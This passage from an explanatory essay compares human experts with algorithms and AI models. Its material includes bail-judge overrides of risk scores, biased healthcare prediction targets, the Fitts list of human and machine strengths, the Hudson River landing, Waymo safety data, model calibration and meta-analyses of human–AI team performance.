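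Those are large gains, but they come from a simulation in which the model's recommendation is always followed. In a real court, a judge sees the score and may override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines these decisions, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

The city's algorithm added up points for facts such as the number of earlier arrests, turned the totals into scores from 1 to 6, and recommended jail for the roughly 16% of defendants with the top score for new crime. It predicted misconduct almost as well as a machine-learning model of the kind Kleinberg and colleagues had built. The judges overrode 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release.

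Comparing misconduct rates directly would be unfair, because a judge who releases more people will normally see more of them get into trouble, however good her judgement is. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores instead:

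effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

A positive number means that the judge's choices about whom to release led to more misconduct. The average was 2.4 percentage points, or about 24 extra cases for every 1,000 people released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

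The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they probably did better because of how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the less skilled gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. The two groups had similar years of experience, but the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

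The estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify the best tenth, so the court could not reliably let only those judges override the algorithm. The court was also a poor setting for studying human insight, because judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing lasted less than five minutes, and judges rarely asked the defendant anything. A proper conversation might help judges learn more, or it might only distract them.

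The pattern extends beyond judges. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which managers who often overrode a hiring recommendation ended up with worse employees, and another study that found no measurable justification for most of doctors' departures from a guideline on irregular heartbeats. A third study gives slight support to human judgement. Doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know when the guideline doesn't fit.

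### Missing outcomes, wrong targets and biased records

These comparisons assume that researchers can tell who was right. In bail cases, they see outcomes only for the defendants who were released, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a crime outside. If judges are good at spotting dangerous people, the defendants they release will be less dangerous than those they jail, even among defendants with identical scores.

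Suppose that a strict judge and a lenient judge each see 1,000 defendants whom the algorithm would release.

| | Released | Misconduct among those released | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Lenient judge | 900 | 135 | 15% |
| Algorithm (releases all) | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

An analyst with only the strict judge's records would assume that the 200 people she jailed were like the 800 she released, and would estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at 10%. The true rate is 20%, because 120 of the 200 she jailed would have committed misconduct if released. The algorithm would look as safe as the judge while releasing 200 more people, even though the judge had noticed something the algorithm did not detect.

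Kleinberg and colleagues faced this problem too. Their main simulation estimated the missing outcomes using released defendants with similar records, which assumes that the judges saw nothing important outside the records. As a check, they took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew, and simulated jailing those the model rated riskiest until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. The model still did better than the stricter judges.

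Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota, which assigned judges to shifts almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. In the table, misconduct rises from 10% to 15% as releases go from 80% to 90%, and continuing the line to 100% gives the missing figure of 20%. The researchers drew lines like this for many score cut-offs. They did not have to extend them far, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, and other ways of drawing them gave similar results. But the conclusion does depend on extending the lines. If the researchers had instead assumed the best and then the worst about everyone in jail, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

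Even complete records may measure the wrong thing. Many American hospitals chose patients for extra care using a program trained to predict what each patient would cost, as a substitute for how ill the patient was. The program predicted costs well, but in 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that it underrated the needs of Black patients, because the health system had been spending less on them than on equally ill white patients. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients it selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

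This objection applies less to bail than to most decisions. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law told judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which the algorithm also predicted. A judge might reasonably care more about violence than about missed hearings, so the researchers repeated the analysis for violent arrests alone, and again with each kind of misconduct weighted by its cost to society, and found similar results. The researchers would not use the same method on sentencing, where the law allows judges several aims and a prediction of reoffending captures only one.

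Judges respond to things other than risk. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon after the vote, and defendants' misconduct had hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases with and without a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. She thinks recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge, who can presumably point to the algorithm if a released defendant does something terrible.

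The complaint that data reflect past bias is harder to answer. Suppose that 20% of the defendants in each of two districts would commit a crime while awaiting trial. If the police catch half the offenders in one district and a quarter in the other, the recorded rearrest rates will be 10% and 5%. A rule trained on those records will rate people from the first district as twice as dangerous as people from the second. Worse, it will seem accurate to anyone who tests it against the same records.

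Defenders of algorithms reply that judges read the same arrest records and add biases of their own. In the New York simulation, the model could reduce both crime and racial disparities. This counters the claim that human judges would be fairer, but it does not correct the flaws in the arrest records. A better reply for bail is that courts record who fails to appear, so this outcome depends much less on where the police patrol. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates.

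Leaving race out of a formula does not reliably make it fairer either. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, cites research on college admissions in which including race made the predictions both fairer and more efficient. He argues more broadly that people choose the data, the period it covers and how the output is used, so a machine that replaces one person's judgement still contains a good deal of other people's judgement.

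### AI models against professionals

The formulas in Meehl's studies needed someone to turn the facts into numbers first. Current AI models can read the case notes themselves, so researchers can test them on much more of an expert's work.

In 2025, Nori and colleagues, a team with ties to Microsoft, used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to compare doctors with a system built from AI models. Both worked towards a diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests. The system was right in 80–85.5% of cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%.

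*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to discount that gap. The cases were extreme, the doctors were generalists, and the researchers did not let them use a search engine or ask a colleague. The team was also testing a Microsoft product. These reasons probably don't fully explain a gap of 60 points or more, but a score on rare diseases is a poor measure of how a doctor or a machine would do in everyday general practice, where most symptoms have minor causes.

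GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, covers 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks, each requiring a finished piece of work, and graders compared the human and AI versions without knowing which was which. The best model that year matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. According to Margondai and colleagues, the graders often disagreed with one another. The test also measures how good the work looks to another professional, whereas researchers in the bail studies could check decisions against what defendants later did.

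The 2025 figures for diagnosis and office work likely understate what the models of late 2026 can do, because models have improved so quickly. Scores on GDPval roughly tripled between the 2024 and 2025 generations. In late 2023, experts with doctorates still beat the best model on a set of difficult science questions by 65% to 39%, but models overtook them within about a year.

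## What can people do better than machines?

The studies that compared experts with formulas mostly tested how well each predicted an outcome from facts already in a file. Most jobs involve more than that. A benefits officer also notices that a signature looks odd, phones an employer, and finds a way to pay people when the computer system is down. A machine could predict outcomes better than the officer and still be worse at these other tasks.

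The best-known list of what people and machines each do better comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). Ten psychologists wrote the report for the US government board planning the future of air traffic control. They named six abilities in which people seemed to surpass the machines of the day and five in which machines seemed to surpass people. They also warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future".

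Seventy-five years later, machines have caught up with people in many of the abilities listed as human strengths, while people have made almost no gains in those listed as machine strengths.

| Ability on the 1951 list | Ahead in 1951 | Ahead in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | People | Machines |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | People | Machines on many set tasks, people in some unusual scenes |
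| Improvising and using flexible procedures | People | Depends on the task; the gap has narrowed |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | People | Machines for storage, people for learning from each new case |
| Reasoning inductively | People | Machines, if they have enough examples |
| Exercising judgement | People | Depends on the case and on who has the facts |
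| Responding fast, and applying force smoothly and precisely | Machines | Machines |
| Doing repetitive, routine tasks | Machines | Machines, though AI models are less consistent than older programs |
| Storing information briefly and then erasing it | Machines | Machines |
| Reasoning deductively, including calculation | Machines | Machines |
| Doing many things at once | Machines | Machines |

Machines caught up with people's sharp senses sooner than with their ability to recognise patterns. Fitts and his co-authors noted in 1951 that the eye can see a match flare up 15 miles away on a dark night, but electronic sensors can now register single particles of light. Their example of pattern recognition was a driver who knows her own car in any light, from any angle and under any amount of dust, which no instrument could do at the time. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history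 of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) reported that computers could beat people at recognising faces and reading lips under certain conditions. In 2014, Cummings still judged computer vision to be far behind human sight and doubted that a driverless car could follow a traffic officer's gestures.

The biggest reversal is in inductive reasoning, which draws a general rule from examples. In 1951 nobody had built a machine that could do it. Most machine learning now works this way. The New York bail model, for example, used past cases to derive a general way of ranking defendants by risk. People still need far fewer examples. Margondai and colleagues report that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. People also keep learning on the job. An officer who gets a claim wrong can remember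 the mistake the next day, whereas a model usually needs retraining or a stored note.

The human lead over machines in improvising has narrowed, though it is hard to say by how much. A machine in 1951 could try only the solutions its designer had planned, but an AI model repairing a program can try approaches that nobody listed beforehand. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles with unfamiliar rules, people succeeded in 62% of attempts, while leading models scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. In another comparison that Margondai and colleagues cite, AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours for a task, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours.

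These results probably overstate the human lead today. The length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months, which would mean a sixfold increase in a year and a half. But 50% is a low standard, and in the same data, the tasks that models complete 80% of the time are only about a quarter as long.

Judgement is the hardest item to assess. Fitts and his co-authors called it a "nebulous ability" and explained it as drawing on experiences that are similar to the present situation but not identical, as an air traffic controller does in an emergency unlike any she has seen. AI models can do something similar with written cases, and in one test of difficult diagnoses they far outscored doctors. But a model can use only the facts it is given, so someone who knows about the professor's broken leg has an advantage over the formula even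 if the formula weighs evidence better.

The five machine advantages have held up, with one exception. The psychologists valued machines for giving uniform responses in routine work, but the newest machines are less uniform than older tools such as points tables. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which models ran a simple simulated business over a long period, every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and never recovered.

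The list also leaves out an advantage people still have, the ability to do varied physical work in a cluttered room, though it includes force and precision among machines' strengths. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to a 2026 Stanford University survey of AI that Margondai and colleagues cite. A care home could therefore automate its medication records long before it could automate helping a resident to dress.

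### The quarrel over the list

Jordan, an early critic, accepted the facts in lists like this one but objected to making the comparison at all. Comparing an officer with a machine means describing the officer's work in terms that also apply to machines, such as speed, memory and error rate. An engineer can then try to build a machine that does better on each. In 1963 Jordan wrote that once a person becomes comparable to a machine, "we do not really need him any more" (quoted by de Winter and Dodou).

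De Winter and Dodou reply that the list credits people with abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as induction. This reply is weaker now, because machine learning handles many tasks that nobody can describe exactly. For example, a program can learn to recognise a friend's face from photographs, even though no programmer can write down how to do it.

Jordan still has a point that such comparisons leave things out. In the invented benefits office, an officer might correctly refuse a claim and then tell the claimant about another benefit, but the count of correctly decided claims doesn't include that extra help. The office can only make sure the help continues if it notices that officers were providing it.

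A different objection, made by Dekker and Woods (2002) in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, is that dividing work by asking who does what cannot succeed, because automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) Critics use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over one task while everything around it stays the same.

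Suppose the benefits office buys software that reads payslips. The officers save time, but they have to learn which payslips the software misreads, correct its mistakes and calm the affected claimants. They may also miss things they used to notice while reading, such as three claimants in a week who had all worked for the same failing employer. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues describe this as new interdependence in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. Handing over part of a job makes the person and the machine rely on each other in new ways, which designers also have to plan for.

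De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a good approximation. They argue that it captures the main pattern in automation, which is that work goes to machines when machines do it better. They add that critics who prefer to talk about teamwork don't say explicitly whether to automate a particular task, and that these critics' theories are hard to test. The complaint is fair, because Dekker and Woods's preferred question, "How do we make them get along together?", gives little help to a manager deciding whether to buy the payslip reader.

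But De Winter and Dodou, who defend the list, treat it as a theory that explains decisions engineers have already made and say it should not guide new ones, so it doesn't help the manager much either. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by making a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". The manager would do better to compare the software with the officers on a sample of payslips, and then try it in one team for some months and count that team's errors, complaints and hours. The trial is needed because the comparison can show that the software reads payslips more accurately, but not whether the office works better with it.

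### Uncertainty, and a landing on the Hudson

Cummings proposes a continuum of rising uncertainty as an alternative to the list. She defines uncertainty as high when nobody can determine the situation precisely, often because information is missing or unreliable. She took three kinds of behaviour from the engineer Jens Rasmussen and added a fourth, expertise, which people gain only by using their knowledge under a wide range of conditions. She argues that a pilot who has flown thousands of hours without a failure is less of an expert than one who dealt with many failures over the same period.

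| Kind of behaviour | In the cockpit | Cummings's advice in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Holding height, heading and speed | Automate, if the sensors are reliable |
| Rules | Finding the right checklist and following it | Consider automating, if the rules are well established and tested |
| Knowledge | Forming a plan when no checklist fits | Use computers to organise and filter information |
| Expertise | Sizing up a new emergency quickly | Rely on human reasoning, with a machine as a teammate |

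The case for human judgement gets stronger further down the table. Her example of a knowledge-based decision is the landing of US Airways Flight 1549 on the Hudson River in 2009. It is a good test of the scheme because investigators worked out in detail what the captain and the computers each did.

An Airbus A320 hit a flock of Canada geese soon after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport. Each engine took in at least two roughly 8-pound birds, and neither could then produce enough thrust to keep the plane flying. The plane was on the water three and a half minutes later, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, and everyone survived.

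No checklist suited the situation. The crew used the one for a double engine failure, but it was written for a plane at high altitude, with time to spare. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2025), US Airways started its simulator exercise for such failures at 25,000 feet and always let the pilots restart an engine. None of the A320 operators investigators contacted trained pilots for losing both engines at low altitude.

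The captain chose the river over an airport, which investigators concluded gave the people on board the best chance of survival, according to the FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025). He also started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity, although the crew never finished the checklist. This improvisation kept the flight computer's full protections working, including the one that prevents a stall, in which the nose is so high that the wings lose lift.

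He did less well at the part of the job that Cummings would give to a computer. Under stress and a heavy workload, he had trouble holding his intended speed, which contributed to a hard touchdown and damage to the fuselage. The computer let him pull the stick fully back without risk of stalling. But in the last 50 feet it also weakened his attempts to raise the nose, even though the plane was still about 3.5 degrees short of its limit, according to an NTSB passage quoted in the pilots' forum discussion *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*.

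All this fits Cummings's scheme well, but it is weaker evidence that only a person could have chosen the river. The aircraft had no program for picking an emergency landing site, so the captain's choice was never compared with a machine's. Whether a gliding plane can reach a runway is largely a calculation. Better machinery would also have helped the captain decide. The engines' electronics could not show the crew that the damage was beyond repair, so the pilots spent valuable time trying to restart the engines.

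The lower half of the table is also out of date. Cummings wrote in 2014 that knowledge-based reasoning was "for now" outside the realm of computers, but AI models now do well at diagnosing rare diseases from written case notes, which is knowledge-based work. Her warning about uncertainty has held up better than her ranking of abilities. A machine may reason very well about the information it receives and still fail because it lacks other information that its designers did not expect it to need.

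### The accidents that pilots prevent

Flight 1549 is famous because a crew's success is seldom so visible. Analysts find human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents, and some planners use that figure to argue for reducing or eliminating the pilot's role. In the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) object that hardly anyone collects data on what pilots do right. They cite an aviation working group's finding that 20% of flights have a malfunction that requires the crew to intervene. Crews handle most of these malfunctions smoothly.

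*Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, 2019) uses a thought experiment to compare how often human error contributes to accidents with how often crews manage malfunctions. Jets made about 244 million departures worldwide between 2007 and 2016 and had 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80% of the accidents, it contributed to about 310. If crews managed a malfunction on 20% of the other flights, they did so about 48.8 million times. Anyone who studies only the 310 accidents therefore misses nearly everything that pilots contribute.

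The 48.8 million figure is not a count of accidents prevented. Many of the malfunctions were presumably minor, and an automatic system might have handled some of them. The calculation also leaves out the errors pilots make on flights that land safely. Researchers from NASA and the FAA have tested crews on hydraulic failures in a Boeing 737 simulator, but their paper, *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, reports that "little or no quantitative data" exists on how many accidents crews prevent.

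Other evidence suggests that people in aviation constantly adapt. In a NASA survey, 75% of control-tower staff said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that their procedures did not specify. They were describing their own work, and may have made it sound better than it was. Flight records are more objective but harder to interpret. Of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, only 12.4% kept fully to the heights and positions in the published arrival routes. Crews and controllers may have been working around storms and traffic, or some may have been imprecise. Either way, an autopilot that followed every published route exactly would not be doing what people do now.

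### Safer cars that entered a closed road

People and driverless cars can be compared more fairly on the road, because both now drive many millions of miles. The number of crashes per mile already reflects the accidents that drivers avoid, so nobody has to estimate those separately.

Waymo's robotaxis crash far less often than human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's claim that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes over about 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. An 82% reduction implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study, covering roughly 50 million miles, that counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. That 68% difference is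 smaller than the one in Waymo's own analysis, but still large.

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that several of the cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries had resulted, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had been offering these rides in five of its 13 operating areas.

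Almost any human driver understands what a row of patrol cars across the road means, including drivers who speed or look at their phones. A self-driving car can therefore be much safer than people on average and much worse in a situation that people find easy. Waymo says nobody was hurt, so its injury figures could not have revealed this problem. If a car had hit a road crew, the figures would have shown the problem only after people were hurt.

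Human drivers and self-driving cars also fail differently. One person's mistake at a closure is weak evidence of how the next driver will behave, whereas a software fault can affect every car in the fleet. Engineers can then correct the whole fleet with one update, but there is no way to correct all human drivers at once. California's response suited the evidence quite well. It kept the cars off the roads where they had shown a dangerous weakness, while they continued to carry passengers on city streets, where their record is good.

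### Knowing when to ask

A driver who cannot make sense of a blocked road can stop and ask for help. For a machine to defer to a person in the same way, it must detect which cases it is likely to get wrong.

AI models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions and lets them decline to answer. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026). The rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026).

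These rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. Suppose that two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and cannot answer the other 300. A model that guesses on 59% of the 300 gives 177 wrong answers and declines 123 questions, while one that guesses on 4% gives 12 wrong answers and declines 288. The second model leaves its users with more unanswered questions, but they know which ones to look up. A low rate alone is weak evidence that a model is good, because a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%.

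Margondai and colleagues count self-knowledge among people's lasting advantages over machines, arguing that human experts typically know the limits of their competence. They cite research from 2024 in which models stated 80–100% confidence whether or not they were right. The results for Gemini suggest that engineers can correct much of this fault, at least for factual questions. The claim about experts is also generous. Kahneman, for example, had misplaced confidence in his assessments of officer candidates.

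A test of factual knowledge does not measure whether a model can notice that a case file is missing information, which is the kind of ignorance that matters most in an office. A claimant's file may look complete and consistent but be wrong because nobody recorded that her employer had threatened her. A model with excellent calibration on written questions could still fail to detect that this decisive fact is missing. An officer would probably miss it too, unless she spoke to the claimant.

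### Ability and position

Many of the remaining human advantages depend on the limits of current technology. Better models and robots could end people's lead in reading unusual road scenes, learning from a few cases or doing housework. According to Margondai and colleagues, AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to matching or exceeding it within one or two years. An organisation that keeps people in a job only because the current machine is weaker should check whether that is still true at least every one or two years.

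Other advantages depend on what a person is in a position to find out. Fitts and colleagues suggested in 1951 that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should decide, and that decisions should be made near where the information arises. A pilot knew how much fuel was left and whether ice was forming, while a controller on the ground knew about the other traffic. Similarly, an officer who meets a claimant can ask why he left his job, see that he has misunderstood the question, and ask again. If a model has only the file, making it better will not supply the information that the officer gets from that conversation.

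Organisations can change who holds such a position, for example by giving a machine more sensors or letting a chatbot interview claimants. Some claimants might tell a chatbot things they would be ashamed to tell an officer, while others might confide only in a person. Better technology is less likely to change who answers for a decision because, as Bradshaw and colleagues point out, only people can take responsibility for the consequences.

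Being able to talk to the person affected by a decision also helps little if the decision-maker doesn't do it. The bail judges had defendants in front of them but rarely asked them anything, and most did worse than the algorithm. If a benefits office keeps its officers because they can talk to claimants, it has to give them time to do so.

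## Do people and machines decide better together?

If an officer can find out things that are not in the file, and a machine weighs the file better than she does, it is natural to use both. Whether the combination succeeds depends on the standard. Augmentation requires only that the officer decide better with the machine than without it, while synergy requires that the two together decide better than either would alone. A company can truthfully advertise that its decision aid provides augmentation even if its customers would make fewer mistakes by leaving every decision to the machine.

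Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) point out in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* that augmentation is a sensible test where the law or the stakes rule out full automation. The office must then keep the officer and only needs to know whether the machine helps her. But Vaccaro et al. think most people who talk about the potential of human–AI teams have synergy in mind, because otherwise they would just use the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

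### What two opinions can add

In the invented benefits office, the staff are right on 80% of claims and the machine on 90%. Suppose that their errors are independent, so that the claims the machine gets wrong are no harder than usual for an officer. Both are then right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of claims, and the rest divide like this:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 72% | 8% |
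| Officer wrong | 18% | 2% |

When the answer is yes or no, the 2% of claims that the officer and the machine both get wrong will almost certainly stay wrong, because the two give the same answer and nobody has a reason to look again. Any improvement has to come from the 26% of claims on which they disagree. An officer who always knew which answer to trust would get 98% of all claims right. Tossing a coin over each disagreement would get half of them right, for a total of 85%, which is between the officer's accuracy alone and the machine's higher accuracy alone.

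Real officers fall somewhere between perfect and random. Let *a* be the share of the machine's correct answers that an officer accepts when she was wrong, and *b* the share of her own correct answers that she keeps when the machine is wrong. The percentage of claims decided correctly is then:

accuracy = 72 + 18a + 8b

This beats the officer's own 80% if 18a + 8b is more than 8, which is easy to achieve, but it beats the machine's 90% only if 18a + 8b is more than 18.

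An officer who accepts 90% of the machine's corrections and keeps half of her own correct answers reaches 72 + 16.2 + 4 = 92.2%, so she achieves synergy. A colleague who accepts half of the corrections and keeps 90% of her own correct answers reaches only 72 + 9 + 7.2 = 88.2%. The colleague does worse, even though she seldom gives up a right answer, because cases where only the machine is right are more than twice as common as cases where only the officer is right. Even someone who never gave up a right answer would have to accept more than about 56% of the machine's corrections to beat the machine working alone.

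Assuming that officers and the machine make errors independently is generous, because a muddled file is hard for both. If officers were wrong on half of the machine's mistakes instead of a fifth, only the officers would be right on 5% of claims and only the machine on 15%. Always choosing the right answer when either had it would then give 95% accuracy. An officer who never abandoned a right answer would need to accept more than two-thirds of the machine's corrections to beat the machine alone.

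People can also add less when the machine is more accurate. If the machine were right on 98% of claims and its errors were independent of the officer's, she would be right and the machine wrong on only 1.6% of claims. To beat the machine, she would have to accept about 92% of its corrections, even if she kept every correct answer of her own.

### Conditions for synergy

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version of this result for yes-or-no decisions. They start from a property called Agreement, which means that if the person and the machine give the same answer, it becomes the final decision. Given Agreement, a pair achieves synergy if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

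- **Human Correction:** when the final decision follows the person against the machine, the person is right more than half the time.
- **Algorithmic Correction:** when the final decision follows the machine against the person, the machine is right more than half the time.

In the benefits office, Human Correction means that 8b > 18(1 − a). The left side is the share of claims on which the officer corrects the machine, and the right side is the share on which she wrongly overrules it. Algorithmic Correction means that 18a > 8(1 − b).

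If the machine is more accurate than the person, Human Correction is enough by itself because it implies Algorithmic Correction. In the example, 8b > 18 − 18a means that 18a > 18 − 8b. Since 18 − 8b is more than 8 − 8b, Algorithmic Correction also holds. If the person is more accurate, Algorithmic Correction is enough by itself.

This is closer to arithmetic than to a discovery about people, and it matches the older rule that overriding a formula improves results only if more than half of the overridden answers were wrong. Its practical use is to identify what an organisation should record: the person's first answer, the machine's answer, the final decision and the correct answer once it is known.

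Campagner and colleagues had such records for seven sets of medical cases. In each set, doctors made a diagnosis, saw advice from an AI system and then made a final decision. The advice was simulated in five sets and came from real AI tools in the other two, which covered spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions. Their counts are enough to calculate *a* and *b* for each set.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Accepted the AI's corrections (*a*) | Kept own correct answers (*b*) |
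|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Inflamed small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |

The doctors improved with advice in all seven sets, but they achieved synergy only in the last three, where they were already slightly ahead of the AI. The spinal result is the most impressive but the least certain, because it rests on 288 decisions. It also broke the Agreement rule, because doctors sometimes abandoned an answer that the AI had just confirmed. Synergy is still possible if the net gain from corrections exceeds the net loss from these reversals.

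In the other four sets, the doctors seem to have fallen short because they accepted only 16–41% of the AI's corrections when they were wrong themselves. Campagner and colleagues instead call the pattern a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI wears away people's habit of correcting it. But the doctors still kept 85–91% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong.

### Hundreds of experiments

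Seven sets of cases from one specialised literature can't show what usually happens. The best evidence on that is a pair of meta-analyses by the same three researchers, who compared performance using Hedges' *g*. This statistic divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores, so researchers can combine results from tests scored on different scales. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.5 means the average person in the better group outscores about 69% of the other group.

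Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis covered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at studies of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Few of those studies were in the earlier set.

| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
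| Effect sizes (single comparisons) | 370 | 1,955 |
| Pair against people alone | *g* = 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | *g* = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pair against the better of the two | *g* = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | *g* = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. On average, people did the task better with AI than without it, but the pair still did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The intervals for 2024 and 2026 overlap, so there is no clear sign that synergy has become easier or harder to achieve. It seems fairly clear that generative AI, despite its wider abilities, did not eliminate the shortfall.

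Results varied widely around these averages. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, the strongest predictor of synergy was whether the person or the AI performed better alone. Pairs beat both members when the person was stronger (*g* = 0.46) and fell well short of the AI when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same kind of participants, the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. A plausible explanation is that people who know a subject well also know when to distrust the AI's advice, while people who are little better than chance at a task have no good basis for overruling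 it.

The effect also varied by task in the 2024 analysis. Pairing people with machines reduced performance when people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27) and seemed to improve it when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain on creative tasks came from only 34 effect sizes and could have been chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Approving or refusing a benefit is a choice from fixed options, so it is the kind of task where pairing reduced performance.

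In the 2026 analysis, augmentation and synergy were both higher when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had found only a hint of this, in three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. In more than 95% of the arrangements in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the poor average for synergy is mainly evidence against that arrangement.

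The evidence on explanations is less settled. The 2024 results showed no detectable difference when AI explained its answers, but in the 2026 results people gained more from AI that did. Vaccaro and colleagues treat all these patterns as ideas to test in new experiments. Studies that divide the work, for example, may differ from the rest in other ways, and the researchers did not correct for testing many patterns at once.

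AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 analysis. Starting from a set of known papers, they followed citations in both directions and collected 15,495 records. They kept 2,403 after reading the abstracts and 420 after reading the papers, then extracted the numbers. The process repeats on a schedule, so the results change as new papers appear. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. An AI model from a different company also checked 30 at each stage, and agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. It found no wrong averages, spreads or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. These results are reassuring, but the samples are small and two AI models can miss the same errors.

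More importantly, few experiments tested the AI alone, so the synergy figure rests on 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments that may be unusual. Without eight outliers, the shortfall shrinks from −0.35 to −0.20. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair, because it uses the higher of the human's and the AI's measured averages, which tends to be inflated by chance. The augmentation figure may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

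### Doctors with AI advice

Many of these experiments tested students or paid online participants on tasks they had never done before. The studies of doctors are a better guide to what happens when the person is an expert.

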